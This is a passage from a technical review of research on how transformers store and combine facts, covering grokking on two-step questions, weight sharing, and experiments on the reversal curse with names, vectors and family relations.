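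They also tested the cause directly by removing every training question in which certain in-distribution facts came second, while still showing those facts alone and in first place. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts in second place and did as well as before on all others. In the normal set-up, the more often a fact had come second in training, the sooner the network could use it in second place in new questions.

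Success with an out-of-distribution fact in first place also depends on the mix of data. It appeared when 80% of the atomic facts were in-distribution, but not when 50% or 30% were. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of internal states. "Tom's wife" and "Paul's doctor" may both lead to Mary, but early in training they produce rather different states. As training continues, the states that in-distribution facts produce for Mary converge, and those from out-of-distribution facts later converge with them, so the second lookup can work the same way for all of them.

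Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence for this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They replaced the state for a bridge entity with the state that a different atomic fact had produced for the same entity, then checked whether the network still answered correctly. Early in training, it usually did not. Success with states from in-distribution facts rose along with accuracy on in-distribution combinations. Success with states from out-of-distribution facts rose later, along with accuracy on questions whose first fact was out-of-distribution.

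Zhang and colleagues also examined what the upper layers learn from a fact that appears alone. When the network receives "Mary" and "birthplace", its lower layers find Leeds by layer 5, and the upper layers only pass it on. A single linear map from the layer-5 state to the final state reproduced this step almost perfectly. The same kind of map worked much less well for two-step questions, where the upper layers must do a lookup. Training on an atomic fact by itself therefore teaches the upper layers to output an answer the lower layers have already found. Zhang and colleagues also trained the upper layers further on out-of-distribution facts, using internal states as input instead of tokens. Accuracy on the questions the network had been failing rose substantially, although this training included no two-step questions.

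### Using the same layers twice

If the problem is that the upper layers lack facts stored in the lower layers, sharing weights between the two halves should help. Wang and colleagues tried this by giving layers 5 to 8 the same weights as layers 1 to 4. Accuracy on out-of-distribution combinations then rose, though much later than accuracy on in-distribution ones.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) varied the number of times a network applies the same four layers. When the network applied them once, as an ordinary four-layer transformer does, it never succeeded on out-of-distribution combinations. It needed about 7,000 passes through the data to succeed when it applied them twice, and about 2,000 when it applied them four times. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as four layers applied twice, also failed, so the extra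 depth alone can't account for the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues report results for all four combinations. The last column gives the accuracy of a GPT-2-style network that applies four layers twice.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Same layers applied twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | Succeeds late | 100% |
| Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | Improves later still | 97% |
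| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Fails | 97% |
| Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Fails | 84% |

Sharing weights worked less well in a Llama-style network, which scored 83% when only the second fact was out-of-distribution and 54% when both were. Sharing weights therefore removes an obstacle but does not guarantee that the network learns to chain every fact it has stored.

### Looking up two facts side by side

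Some tasks that combine two facts do not need two copies of them. Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare people, for example by deciding whether Tom is younger than Mary, older, or the same age. Atomic facts gave the value of each of 20 attributes for 1,000 entities. Inferred facts gave the result of comparing two entities on one attribute. The researchers again kept some of the atomic facts, this time 10%, out of the comparisons.

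The network grokked this task too, and it also succeeded on out-of-distribution facts. In the traced circuit, the lower layers look up Tom's age at the position of "Tom" and Mary's age at the position of "Mary". The upper layers then compare the two ages and choose a word such as "younger". Neither lookup depends on the other, so both can use the same layers, and one copy of each fact is enough. Ages that appeared in training only as standalone facts are stored in the same place as the others, so the network can compare them too.

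A harder version of this task comes closest to reversing a relation. It depends on antisymmetry (if Tom is younger than Mary, then Mary is older than Tom) and transitivity (if Tom is younger than Mary and Mary is younger than Ann, then Tom is younger than Ann). The researchers left out the attribute values of some entities and gave only a few comparisons between these entities and the rest. They tested the network by asking it to compare two entities whose values it had never seen.

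Suppose that training includes these facts:

- Tom is younger than Ben.
- Carl is older than Dave.
- Ben is 30 and Dave is 50.

Tom's and Carl's ages are missing. Reversing the second fact gives "Dave is younger than Carl", and comparing the known ages gives "Ben is younger than Dave". Chaining the three comparisons shows that Tom is younger than Carl. The network answered such questions correctly 99.3% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models in 2024, scored at most 37.3% with the relevant facts in their prompts. Guessing would score 33.3%.

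But the network could do this without reversing anything. When Wang and colleagues tested it on the missing values, it got most of them right, so it had evidently used the comparisons to place each entity on a scale. A network that has an age for Tom and an age for Carl can compare them in either order. The training data also made this much easier than reversing a marriage. It contained 108,000 comparisons involving an entity with missing values, or about 54 for each such entity and attribute. Those are 3% of all possible such comparisons, counting both orders, so the network very probably saw these entities in both positions. No scale links the two people in a randomly matched couple, and reversing a fact about them seen in only one direction means producing one name out of thousands, while a comparison requires only one of three relation words.

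### Late success with a different circuit

A late rise in accuracy does not prove that a network has built the circuit described above. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, using networks with shared layers because ordinary ones fail on out-of-distribution combinations. Their standard network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge entity became readable in its middle layers for out-of-distribution questions, but the accuracy of its final answers levelled off only after a million steps.

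They gave a second network extra training questions that combined each relevant out-of-distribution fact with an in-distribution one, placing the out-of-distribution fact first in some questions and second in others. Within 300,000 steps, the network could answer questions combining two out-of-distribution facts, and the bridge entity was readable whenever the network answered correctly. It later took in new facts about as well as the standard network did. They think the path from the first fact through the bridge entity to the second exists early for in-distribution facts, and that grokking gradually connects other facts to this path over long training rather than giving the network a new way of reasoning.

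This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that a network has to be trained on a fact in the place where it will need to use it. The second network could skip the long training because the extra questions gave it practice that the standard network never had. Long training is still useful because someone with only the atomic facts for some part of the data could not write such questions without already knowing which facts combine and what the answers are.

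A third network received extra questions with the out-of-distribution fact only in second place. Its accuracy on out-of-distribution combinations rose late, much as in ordinary grokking, but the logit lens did not reveal the bridge entity in its middle layers. The researchers call this fake grokking. The logit lens result alone does not establish that the grokking was fake, because in one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, the network at first represented bridge entities in a readable form, then stopped using that form while its accuracy on new questions kept rising.

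He and colleagues got better evidence by fine-tuning the networks on 2,000 new atomic facts. The training data also included 8,000 of the old facts and the two-step questions that combined them, but no two-step questions about the new facts. The network with the unreadable bridge memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. The networks with a readable bridge could combine them immediately when the new fact came first. When it came second, they found the bridge entity but gave the wrong answer.

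That last failure is surprising because these networks use the same layers for both lookups. Sharing weights had eventually let them combine the original out-of-distribution facts, but brief fine-tuning did not let them combine new ones. The researchers conclude that a network needs either another long period of training or many more examples that use the new facts. A quick fine-tuning test can therefore underestimate what a network would learn to do with the same facts if trained longer.

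### Showing a fact in the right place

Wang and colleagues blamed the out-of-distribution failure on the transformer's design, in which each layer has its own weights. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got an ordinary eight-layer transformer to succeed by changing how the training data presented atomic facts.

In a two-step question such as "Tom wife birthplace", the network forms its representation of Mary, Tom's wife, at the second position and reads "birthplace" at the third. When an atomic fact appears on its own, "Mary" is at the first position and "birthplace" at the second. Venuto and Venuto therefore added a second version of every atomic fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moves "Mary" and "birthplace" to the second and third positions, as in the two-step question. The added examples contain no new information and no two-step questions.

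They ran their main experiments on a smaller dataset, with 200 entities, 20 relations and φ = 12.6. Accuracy on out-of-distribution combinations rose late and eventually reached 100%, while without the extra versions it stayed near zero. They then removed parts of the data to see which were necessary:

- When only the out-of-distribution facts had the extra version, the network failed on out-of-distribution combinations.
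- When all the in-distribution facts had it but only some of the out-of-distribution facts did, the network succeeded only partly.
- When they removed all two-step questions from training, the network failed on in-distribution combinations too.

So the new position was not enough by itself. The network also had to learn to chain facts from the two-step questions, and the in-distribution facts had to appear in the same format as the out-of-distribution ones. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format leads the network to process both sets of facts in the same way, which would let it apply a skill learned on one set to the other.

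They have not shown that this happens inside the network. The placeholder matches the positions of the second lookup but not its depth, because "Mary" still enters at the bottom of the network, whereas the bridge state forms around layer 5. Their evidence is accuracy curves, so it is unclear whether the upper layers now store the out-of-distribution facts or the network has found another solution. On a dataset of the original size, accuracy was still imperfect when training stopped, and giving the extra version to only some out-of-distribution facts didn't help. But the success on the small dataset shows that an ordinary transformer can solve the problem without shared layers.

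### Identity statements and direct links

The identity statements described in the section on theory, which helped with reversal, came from work on two-step questions. In *Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained networks on atomic facts and a statement of the form "Mary is Mary" for each bridge entity, but no two-step questions. GPT-2-style networks trained this way answered some two-step questions correctly, whereas they failed completely without the identity statements.

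In the simplest version of Lin, Chen and Xu's task, each subject a has one bridge entity b, which has one answer c. Training covers a → b and b → c, and the identity statements add b → b. The test asks for c, given a and the two relations. They prove that a one-layer network that adds up the scores from each input token gives the correct answer the highest score when training includes the identity statements and there are enough entities. They also prove that a wrong answer scores higher when the identity statements are left out.

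Like the theory of reversal, the proof relies on a preference for a small nuclear norm. For a single chain without relations, the matrix has the same form as the one for Tom and Mary. The entry that no training example requires now links a directly to c, and the network again fills it in. The relation words then only determine which group is selected, the bridge entities or the answers.

The network therefore associates a with c because both have strong links to b, rather than looking up b and then c. If a subject has C possible answers, depending on which relation comes first, a network that ignores this relation will be right only 1/C of the time. Accuracy did fall as C increased. Starting from smaller weights or using stronger weight decay helped, and the states for "a with its first relation" then moved closer to those for b, which suggests that these networks were doing something more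 like looking up b first.

Lin, Chen and Xu also found signs of the shortcut in pretrained models. After fine-tuning on single facts, the models gave a higher probability to an author's birthplace even when the prompt left out the author and said, nonsensically, that the novel "was born in the city of". Venuto and Venuto tried identity statements on their own task, in which any of 20 relations can come first or second, and again removed all two-step questions. Accuracy was zero for both in-distribution and out-of-distribution combinations. The two results are compatible, because the original experiments used only one relation in second place and at most nine in first place. Together they suggest that identity statements help mainly when an association between names is almost enough to give the answer.

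### Where a reversed question would look

In these experiments, a network can use a fact only if it is stored in the layers where the circuit retrieves it. In an ordinary transformer, a lookup in the upper layers cannot use Mary's birthplace if it is stored only in the lower layers. The network succeeds at the comparison task because its circuit retrieves every fact from the same layers.

Reversal adds a different obstacle, because Tom and Mary's marriage is stored under Tom's name, which a question about Mary's husband doesn't include. An out-of-distribution fact about Mary's birthplace is at least stored under the right name, since both the training sentence and the second lookup start from "Mary". All the two-step questions, in training and in the tests, run from subject to object, so none of these results show that a network can find a fact from its object. Sharing layers would make the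 stored facts available at more depths, but would not by itself let the network look up Tom under Mary's name.

The storage count also gives less reason to expect grokking for reversal than for two-step questions. An atomic fact can take part in many inferred facts, but it has only one reverse, so φ can't exceed 1. A network that memorises n couples in both directions stores 2n items. It would need only half as many if it could store each couple once and read the entry from either end, whereas the rule for two-step questions needed about a quarter as many items as memorising did at φ = 7.2. If the network needs a second copy of each couple that it can look up by the other partner's name, it saves nothing. For a couple that training shows in only one direction, that second copy would add weight without helping the network fit any training example.

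## Experiments that train models from scratch to reverse facts

Experimenters who train a network from scratch control everything it could learn about reversal. Three studies have trained networks this way on data that included many pairs stated in both directions, and their results seem to conflict. Wang and Sun trained ordinary transformers that recovered most of the missing reverses. The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained for *Latent learning* recovered almost none. The models in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* handled inverse words such as "husband" and "wife", but did badly when a question gave the names in the opposite order from the training text.

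### One vector for each entity

In Wang and Sun's simplest setting, each entity is represented by a single learnable vector instead of a name. The network uses the same vector when the entity is the subject and when it is a possible answer. Given Tom's vector and the relation "wife", the network has to score Mary's vector above all the others.

On the missing reverses, these transformers reached a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.975. That can be turned into a minimum accuracy. If the right answer comes first on a share a of the questions, each remaining question contributes at most 1/2, so

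MRR ≤ a + (1 − a)/2, which gives a ≥ 2 × MRR − 1.

The right entity therefore ranked first at least 62% of the time in the weakest case and at least 95% in the best. The networks must have generalized the rule from the entities they had seen in both directions. Allen-Zhu and Li had concluded that left-to-right language models cannot do inverse search however they are trained. This result counts against a broad reading of that claim, although these networks are not much like language models because their entities have no names.

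A toy calculation shows why a single vector might help. Suppose that "wife" moves a vector by a fixed step s and that "husband" moves it by −s, which a network could learn from couples it has seen in both directions. Training on "Tom's wife is Mary" then adjusts the two people's vectors until

v(Tom) + s = v(Mary).

Subtracting s from both sides gives v(Mary) − s = v(Tom), which is the reversed fact. For example, if s is (3, 0) and Tom is at (1, 2), then Mary is at (4, 2), and "husband" subtracts s to return to (1, 2).

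Now suppose the network keeps one set of vectors, u, for subjects and another, a, for answers. The training fact gives u(Tom) + s = a(Mary), while the reversed question needs u(Mary) − s = a(Tom). Neither u(Mary) nor a(Tom) appears in the first equation, so learning the fact doesn't help the network learn its reverse. Real networks may not represent relations as steps, but reversal would still depend on a shared vector. In the first model of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, training could not adjust the vectors.

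### Names made of two tokens

When Wang and Sun gave the entities two-token names, the model scored 0.0% on the reverses missing from training, even after three million training steps. This is one of the few failures in the literature that can't easily be explained by too little training.

Wang and Sun connect the reversal curse to the binding problem, an old question in cognitive science about how a brain or a network joins separate features into one concept and keeps that concept apart from others. They propose two causes, which they call inconsistency and entanglement.

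Inconsistency means that the network represents an entity differently as a subject and as an answer. When it reads "Tom Reed" at the start of a question, it can combine the two tokens over several layers into one internal state that stands for the man. When Tom Reed is the answer, it doesn't have to form that state, because it only has to output "Tom" and then, given "Tom", output "Reed". This corresponds to the toy calculation with two sets of vectors. Grosse and colleagues had suggested something similar for large pretrained models.

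Entanglement means that learning about one entity also changes the representations of others with similar names. The effect is easiest to see in a linear version. Let x(n) be the sum of the vectors for the two tokens in name n, and let h(n) = W x(n) be the network's representation of the person. If g is the gradient of the error with respect to h(n), a training step of size η changes W by −η g x(n)ᵀ. The representation of any other name m then changes by

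Δh(m) = −η (x(n) · x(m)) g,

where x(n) · x(m) measures how much the two names overlap.

If token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, "Tom Reed" overlaps with itself by 2, with "Tom Hall" by 1 and with "Ann Hall" by 0. A training step that moves Tom Reed's representation by 0.10 therefore moves Tom Hall's by 0.05 in the same direction, although the two men are unrelated. If ten people share each first name and ten share each surname, 18 other people share one of Tom Reed's two names. One training step on each of them, in unrelated directions, moves his representation by about 0.05 × √18 = 0.21, roughly twice as far as one step on his own facts.

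Training can repair this interference for any fact in the training data, because the interference raises the error on that fact and later steps reduce it. A reversed fact that is missing from the data produces no error, so training does not correct it. If each entity has its own separate vector, the overlap is zero and this problem does not arise.

However, shared names don't always prevent generalisation. In the two-step questions of the previous section, they only delayed success on in-distribution combinations. Those questions all ran from subject to object, the direction in which training had stored the facts. Inconsistency therefore seems to be the more basic obstacle, though the two-token experiment introduces shared names and inconsistency at the same time.

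### Predicting a representation instead of a word

To deal with inconsistency, Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an internal representation of the missing part of its input, whereas a language model predicts the tokens themselves. In the example of the couple, the network first turns the tokens "Tom" and "Reed" into one vector. It then uses that vector and the relation "wife" to predict another vector, and training brings this prediction close to the vector the network computes from Mary's name. Training also has to keep different people's vectors apart, because otherwise the network could make every prediction perfect by giving everyone the same vector.

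The model now uses the same kind of representation for Mary as an answer and as a subject. This design did generalise to reversed facts missing from the training data. Wang and Sun describe it as the first to break the reversal curse without specially augmenting the training data or giving the network access to later tokens.

Adding memory layers improved the results further. A memory layer holds a large table of vectors, and each input uses only a few of them. If "Tom Reed" and "Tom Hall" select different entries, they overlap less in the update formula and so interfere less. The researchers also varied how many entities shared each part of a name and how wide the network was. Width matters because random vectors overlap less in more dimensions. Two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, which is 0.125 for 64 dimensions and 0.031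 for 1,024. The researchers report that their experiments support both proposed causes.

The method depends on what Wang and Sun call human scaffolding. Predicting Mary's representation requires knowing which tokens make up her name and that those tokens form a unit worth predicting. A researcher who wrote the data can supply this information, but ordinary text doesn't mark where each concept begins and ends, and many concepts have no fixed name. Wang and Sun leave getting networks to learn this kind of binding with less help as an open challenge. Their results therefore show more clearly what an ordinary transformer lacks when it fails on multi-token names than how to repair a language model.

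### Learning only what the task uses

Multi-token names can't fully explain why models fail to reverse facts, because the entities in Lampinen and colleagues' dataset had one token each. Coda-Forno and colleagues, who reused the dataset, describe every fact in it as exactly three tokens: an entity, a relation and another entity. When they repeated the experiment with next-token prediction, accuracy on the missing reverses was again near zero.

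The original network had 12 layers and states of 1,024 numbers. Each fact in its training data appeared several times, with random tokens before and after it. One document in eight gave a fact and its reverse together, but the reverses of 200 facts were left out of training and used as the test. The network learned the forward versions of those 200 facts well enough to complete them after unfamiliar opening tokens. It could also reverse a fact when the prompt contained it. The test seems to require only these two abilities, yet the network's accuracy on the 200 reverses was close to zero over four runs.

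Too few examples of the rule can hardly be the reason. The 24-layer networks of Zhu and colleagues had 140 couples to learn from, while this one had 19,800 pairs seen in both directions. The test entities were also familiar from reversed sentences. Each entity was the subject of 20 forward facts and, on average, almost 20 reverses, so a network that failed a reversed question about an entity had usually learned many other reversed facts about it. The description doesn't specify whether two entities could share an object, which would give a reversed question more than one right answer, but this can't have mattered much because masked training reached 100% on the same benchmark.

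Lampinen and colleagues explain the failure by claiming that when a network trains on a text, a question about it and the answer, this will not, in general, store the answer to a different question about the text in the weights. The claim applies even to a question the network could answer with the text in its prompt, having learned from other texts how to answer questions of that type. For example, if the text is "Tom's wife is Mary", training can improve the answer to "Who is Tom's wife?". The answer to "Who is Mary's husband?" follows from the same text, but training never requires the network to produce it.

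They call the missing ability latent learning, after experiments with rats by Hugh Blodgett in 1929 and later Edward Tolman. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but still learned where to find them, though this was of no use to the rats at the time. When they later needed food or water, they went quickly to the right place.

A second experiment found the same problem in a task other than reversal. It used 4,096 invented codebooks, each mapping 40 symbols to other symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's mappings, and others used the codebook to encode a message. For some codebooks, certain mappings appeared in the list but never in an encoded message. The network could recite those mappings, and it could encode with them if the list was in the prompt. It could also encode messages with the codebook's other mappings. But when it had to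 encode with the listed-only mappings from memory, its performance was close to zero. This resembles the out-of-distribution failure on two-step questions.

The proposed remedy is to put the relevant document back into the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues did this with an oracle, meaning that they chose a document they knew to be useful and added some irrelevant ones. The network then reversed the test facts well. Adding only irrelevant documents did not help, and neither did training on much larger batches without retrieved documents, so these controls rule out simpler reasons for the improvement. The network also needed some training documents that contained a fact together with its reverse. Without these, it reached only about 12% even with the right text in its prompt, presumably because it had not learned how to use it.

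Retrieval of this kind turns a question about stored facts into a question about text in the prompt, but does not change how the network stores those facts. Letting a model reason before it answers has a similar limitation. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) concludes that strict reversal of stored facts remains difficult even with reasoning. In that paper, a model trained to reason about Berglund's celebrities proposed candidate names and checked each one by recalling its description, which is the direction the model was trained in.

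The claim about weights would be too strong as a general law. Wang and Sun's networks with one vector per entity got most of the missing reverses right, even though no training step required them either. Lampinen and colleagues allow for such exceptions, since they expect failure only where the new task is "sufficiently different" from the trained one, but they give no measure of how different that is. The toy calculation suggests one possible criterion, which is whether answering the new question uses the same parameters that the old question trained.

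### Separating the order of names from the meaning of words

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* tests a change of relation word and a change in the order of the names separately. After training on "Tom is the husband of Mary", a model can get four kinds of question:

| Question | Right answer | Relation word | Order of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom is the husband of who?" | Mary | Same | Same |
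| "Who is the wife of Tom?" | Mary | Inverse | Same |
| "Who is the husband of Mary?" | Tom | Same | Opposite |
| "Mary is the wife of who?" | Tom | Inverse | Opposite |

The models were GPT-2-style transformers, usually with 12 layers. Their training text described groups of three people, each with a first, middle and last name drawn from pools of 100. Within each group, one pair had an inverse relation such as husband and wife, one pair had a symmetric relation such as friend, and all three people had jobs. Most groups appeared with both directions of each relation. Another 500 groups appeared with only one direction and served as the test. The researchers wrote several versions of each group's paragraph, varying the wording and sentence order. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about the groups that had appeared with both directions.

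With 2,000 complete groups, accuracy rose above 95% on questions that used the inverse word and kept the names in the same order, but peaked at about 50% on questions that used the same word and put the names in the opposite order. In every direct comparison of the two orders, accuracy was far lower for the opposite order, and the gap was the same for symmetric relations as for inverse ones. A symmetric relation such as "friend" is its own inverse, so a failure to understand inverse words can't explain the gap there. The researchers conclude that the order of the names causes the reversal failure.

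That conclusion is well supported, but the high scores with inverse words are weaker evidence than they seem that the models learned what those words mean. In a test group, each person is the subject of at most one sentence about another person. If "Tom" is always followed by "Mary" in such sentences, a model can answer "Who is the wife of Tom?" with the name that follows Tom, even if it hasn't learned what "wife" means. The same models also scored near zero when they had to complete the inverse relation for two new people introduced in the prompt, which would be surprising if they had learned what the words meant.

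The 50% on opposite-order questions could also come from guessing. A model that had learned only which three people belong together would be right half the time if it guessed between the other two. It could have learned these groupings from the shuffled paragraphs. If the sentence about Mary's job came before the one about the marriage, next-token prediction trained the model to produce "Tom" after a text that already contained "Mary". The model therefore did not see these facts in strictly one direction, as the model in Wang and Sun's experiment did when it scored zero.

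The study also reports, based on questions about jobs, that training on both orders removes the gap. The training text included sentences that began with the job and sentences that began with the person, and accuracy was almost the same on the two question formats, "What is the job of Tom?" and "Tom's job is what?" But both formats give the person and ask for the job, so the comparison does not test whether the model can recall the person from the job.

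### What changes with more examples

Increasing the number of complete groups made the models worse at answering questions about stored facts but better at prompts about new people. With 200,000 groups, accuracy on stored facts fell below 5% even for same-order questions. Deeper networks did much better on large datasets, which suggests that the 12-layer models lacked the capacity to store so many names. Accuracy on prompts about new people rose from near zero to near perfect. This improvement began beyond 2,000 groups when the model had to complete a sentence such as "Mary is the wife of" after a statement of the marriage, and beyond 20,000 when the prompt was a question.

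More varied text also improved accuracy. With 10,000 groups, accuracy on completing inverse relations was 13.5% when each group had one version of its paragraph, 66.6% with five versions and 95.0% with ten.

With enough data, two-layer models reached about 85% on completions about new people, but their accuracy on stored facts stayed near zero throughout, which shows how separate the two abilities are. This fits the results of Lampinen and colleagues, whose network also reversed facts in the prompt well but failed to reverse them from its weights.

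It is unclear how much the models learned about meaning from these examples. When a prompt states one relation between two people and then names one of them, only the other name makes sense as the answer. The researchers acknowledge that simple matching might solve some of these prompts. Part of the sudden improvement could come from the model learning to copy an unfamiliar name from its prompt. A rule about grandfathers, which requires combining two statements about three people, was harder. Accuracy was near zero with 50,000 groups and 47.6% with 100,000.

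Accuracy also rose abruptly when they continued training a pretrained GPT-2, though this model needed more data. Its accuracy on inverse completions was 37.5% after training on 30,000 groups and 98.9% after 50,000. They did not test whether it could reverse stored facts.

### A comparison with a diffusion model

If the left-to-right order causes the gap, a model that doesn't work left to right should not show it. The researchers tested this with a masked diffusion model the same size as their usual transformer.

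The researchers also had to change the data. When a paragraph contains both "Tom is the husband of Mary" and "Mary is the wife of Tom", random masking rarely hides all of either sentence, so the network could fill in the gaps in one by copying from the other. They therefore used complete paragraphs for only a quarter of the training text, single sentences for another quarter, and random selections of sentences for the remaining half.

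The diffusion model recalled stored facts about people almost equally well in both orders, averaging about four percentage points better in the opposite order. This fits the explanation based on order, but the comparison changed the attention, the training objective and the mix of data all at once, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. The researchers regard the result as qualitative evidence because they had not fully worked out how to fine-tune the diffusion model to answer questions.

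### The designs side by side

The three studies differ in many ways besides their results. The table also includes Kim and colleagues' family-relations experiment, in which some runs succeeded and others failed.

| | Wang and Sun | Lampinen and colleagues | *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | One vector each, or two-token names | One token each | Three-part names | Three-part names, of which families share two parts |
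| Facts | At most 12 per entity as subject | About 40 per entity as subject | 7 per group of three people, 5 in test groups | 36 per family of ten, 24 in test families |
| Training length | 3 million steps | Not stated | 460 to 2,000 passes, about 8,000 to 180,000 steps | 20 passes, with 1,000 orderings of each family's facts in each |
| Weight decay | 0.25 | Not stated | 0.1 | 0 to 6 |
| What the model predicts | The answer entity or its name | Each next token, including random ones | Each next token, then answers to questions | Each next token |
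| Measure | MRR; 0.0% reported for two-token names | Accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Result on missing reverses | 0.81 to 0.975 with one vector, 0.0% with two tokens | Near zero | Far below same-order questions | Near perfect in some runs, low in others |

The number of passes can be a misleading measure of how often a model saw each fact. Each fact in the families appeared 1,000 times per pass, or 20,000 times over 20 passes. The facts in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, with 2,000 groups and ten versions of each paragraph, also appeared about 20,000 times, but over 2,000 passes.

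Weight decay figures need a similar adjustment, because each step shrinks the weights in proportion to the decay multiplied by the learning rate. That study used learning rates of up to 0.0006, while Kim and colleagues used rates of up to 0.0003. A decay of 1.0 in Kim and colleagues' models therefore removes about five times as much of each weight per step as a decay of 0.1 in the other study, although the decay value is ten times as large.

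### Which differences could explain the conflict

The choice of measure can't explain the difference in results, because an MRR of 0.81 means an accuracy of at least 62%, which is far from zero. The way the studies divided their data doesn't explain it either. Wang and Sun kept their test entities out of all pairs shown in both directions, which should have made their test harder than that of Lampinen and colleagues.

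The form of the names explains part of the conflict. In Wang and Sun's study, representing each name as two tokens instead of one vector removed all success, and the three-part names in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* would raise the same difficulties. The partial success of Kim and colleagues is only weak evidence against this, because relatives share a middle and last name, so a question about someone's father already contains two thirds of the answer. Their models can also infer parents partly by combining other facts about the family.

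Wang and Sun's one-vector networks still differ in several ways from those of Lampinen and colleagues. Even when each entity has only one token, a transformer can use one vector for that token as input and another for it as output. Lampinen and colleagues don't state whether their transformer did this. If it did, it would have had the inconsistency problem even without multi-token names.

Position is another possible explanation. Wang and Sun trained transformers without positional encoding on facts with no surrounding text. Lampinen and colleagues placed their facts between random tokens, which the network also had to predict. In the letter-pair experiments described in the section on theory, changing only the positional encoding greatly changed reverse accuracy. Those experiments used masked models, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

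Training length and regularisation could matter just as much. Lampinen and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00003, a twentieth of the peak rate in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, and list no weight decay. In the efficiency theory of grokking, there is only weak pressure on a network without weight decay to replace memorised entries with a rule, and a low learning rate would further delay any switch. This explanation is a guess, because none of the three studies made a failing network succeed by changing these settings one at a time. A useful experiment would train a network on Lampinen and colleagues' 1,000 entities with shared input and output vectors, then add weight decay, and then extend the run to three million steps.

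### Late generalisation or only success

None of these results establishes grokking on reversed facts. Wang and Sun's one-vector networks succeeded, and they trained long enough for a late rise in scores, but the best score in a run does not show whether success came late. For two-token names, the same long training of three million steps brought no improvement.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* uses the word "grokking" for a jump in accuracy during training on 20,000 groups. After about 20 passes through the data, the model's accuracy on prompts about new people rose abruptly to near-perfect. At about 37 steps per pass, that is roughly step 730, soon after the learning rate's 500-step warmup ended. The best results for that dataset took about 1,400 passes.

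The model could complete relations between new people before it could answer questions about the people it had trained on. The researchers note that grokking usually happens in the opposite order. Grokking is defined by a rise that is both abrupt and late, and this abrupt rise came early. It also involved facts given in the prompt, so it isn't evidence that a network learned, early or late, to reverse a fact stored in its weights.

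## What is stored inside models that can reverse facts

A model that can name both Tom's wife and Mary's husband may store the marriage as one record that it can read in either direction, or as two records, one under each name. Its answers would be the same in both cases until a fact is edited. Suppose Tom remarries, and an engineer updates only the model's answer to "Who is Tom's wife?". The model would then also name Tom as the new wife's husband if it stored one record, but not if it stored two.

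Better test questions can't settle whether a model stores a fact in both directions or only one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, and all but one of the other models tested also did worse in reverse. When the questions came with answer options, the reversed ones were no harder than the direct ones. The paper concludes that the models know the association in both directions and fail only at recall. But a model given a list of options can check each name against a forward fact, as in the multiple-choice tests of Lin and colleagues, so the result fits either kind of storage. Measuring and changing what is inside the models gives better evidence.

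### Families with missing parents

Kim and colleagues invented 1,000 families of ten people, all with the same family tree. Two older couples each have a son and a daughter. The son of one couple marries the daughter of the other, and they also have a son and a daughter. Eight relations (husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister) give 36 facts per family. Everyone in a family has the same middle and last names, so a typical training sentence is "Kyle Francis Barton wife Katrina Francis Barton".

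Training included all 36 facts for 500 families. For the other 500, it left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers, which were used as the test. The model could learn from the complete families how parents relate to sons and daughters, but then had to apply this to families in which it had only seen the parent named first.

Researchers trained 27 transformers, each with 12 layers and about 206 million parameters, using nine levels of weight decay from 0 to 6 and three random starting points at each level. All 27 reached 100% accuracy on the training facts. The models with weight decay below 1.0 did badly on the missing parents. At higher levels, some runs reached near-perfect accuracy on them, while others stayed at low accuracy.

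This looks like a setting for grokking, since weight decay separates networks that only fit their training data from networks that generalise. Kim and colleagues plot training and test accuracy for every run, but they discuss only the accuracy each run reached, not whether test accuracy was still low after training accuracy had levelled off. Their results therefore link reversal to weight decay but do not establish that generalisation was delayed.

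### Three ways to represent a relation

To see what distinguished the successful runs, Kim and colleagues compared a run that scored above 98% on the missing parents with one that scored below 40%, which is close to guessing because only three men in each family are fathers. They recorded the internal state at the last token of each person's name, a vector of 896 numbers, and tested three ideas about how a relation r might link a subject's vector s to an object's vector o.

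| Probe | Formula | What would give the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | o′ ≈ W s + b | The inverse of W, if it has one |
| Translational | o ≈ s + v | The opposite step, −v |
| Bilinear | score = sᵀMo | The transpose of M |

In the linear probe, o′ is the final state from which the network outputs its answer. The researchers calculated W from how much o′ moves when s changes slightly, averaged over ten facts and scaled up, rather than fitting it to the right answers. For the translational probe, v is the average difference between object and subject. The bilinear probe uses a matrix M to score a pair of people instead of predicting a vector. The score should be 1 if the relation holds between them and 0 if it doesn't.

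The bilinear form suits reversal because one matrix can serve both directions. Let Tom be s = (1, 0) and Mary be o = (0, 1), and let the matrix for "wife" be

M = [[0, 1], [0, 0]].

Then sᵀM is the top row, (0, 1), and multiplying it by Mary's vector gives 1, so "Tom's wife is Mary" counts as true. For "Mary's wife is Tom", oᵀM is the bottom row, (0, 0), and the score is 0. The transpose swaps rows and columns:

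Mᵀ = [[0, 0], [1, 0]].

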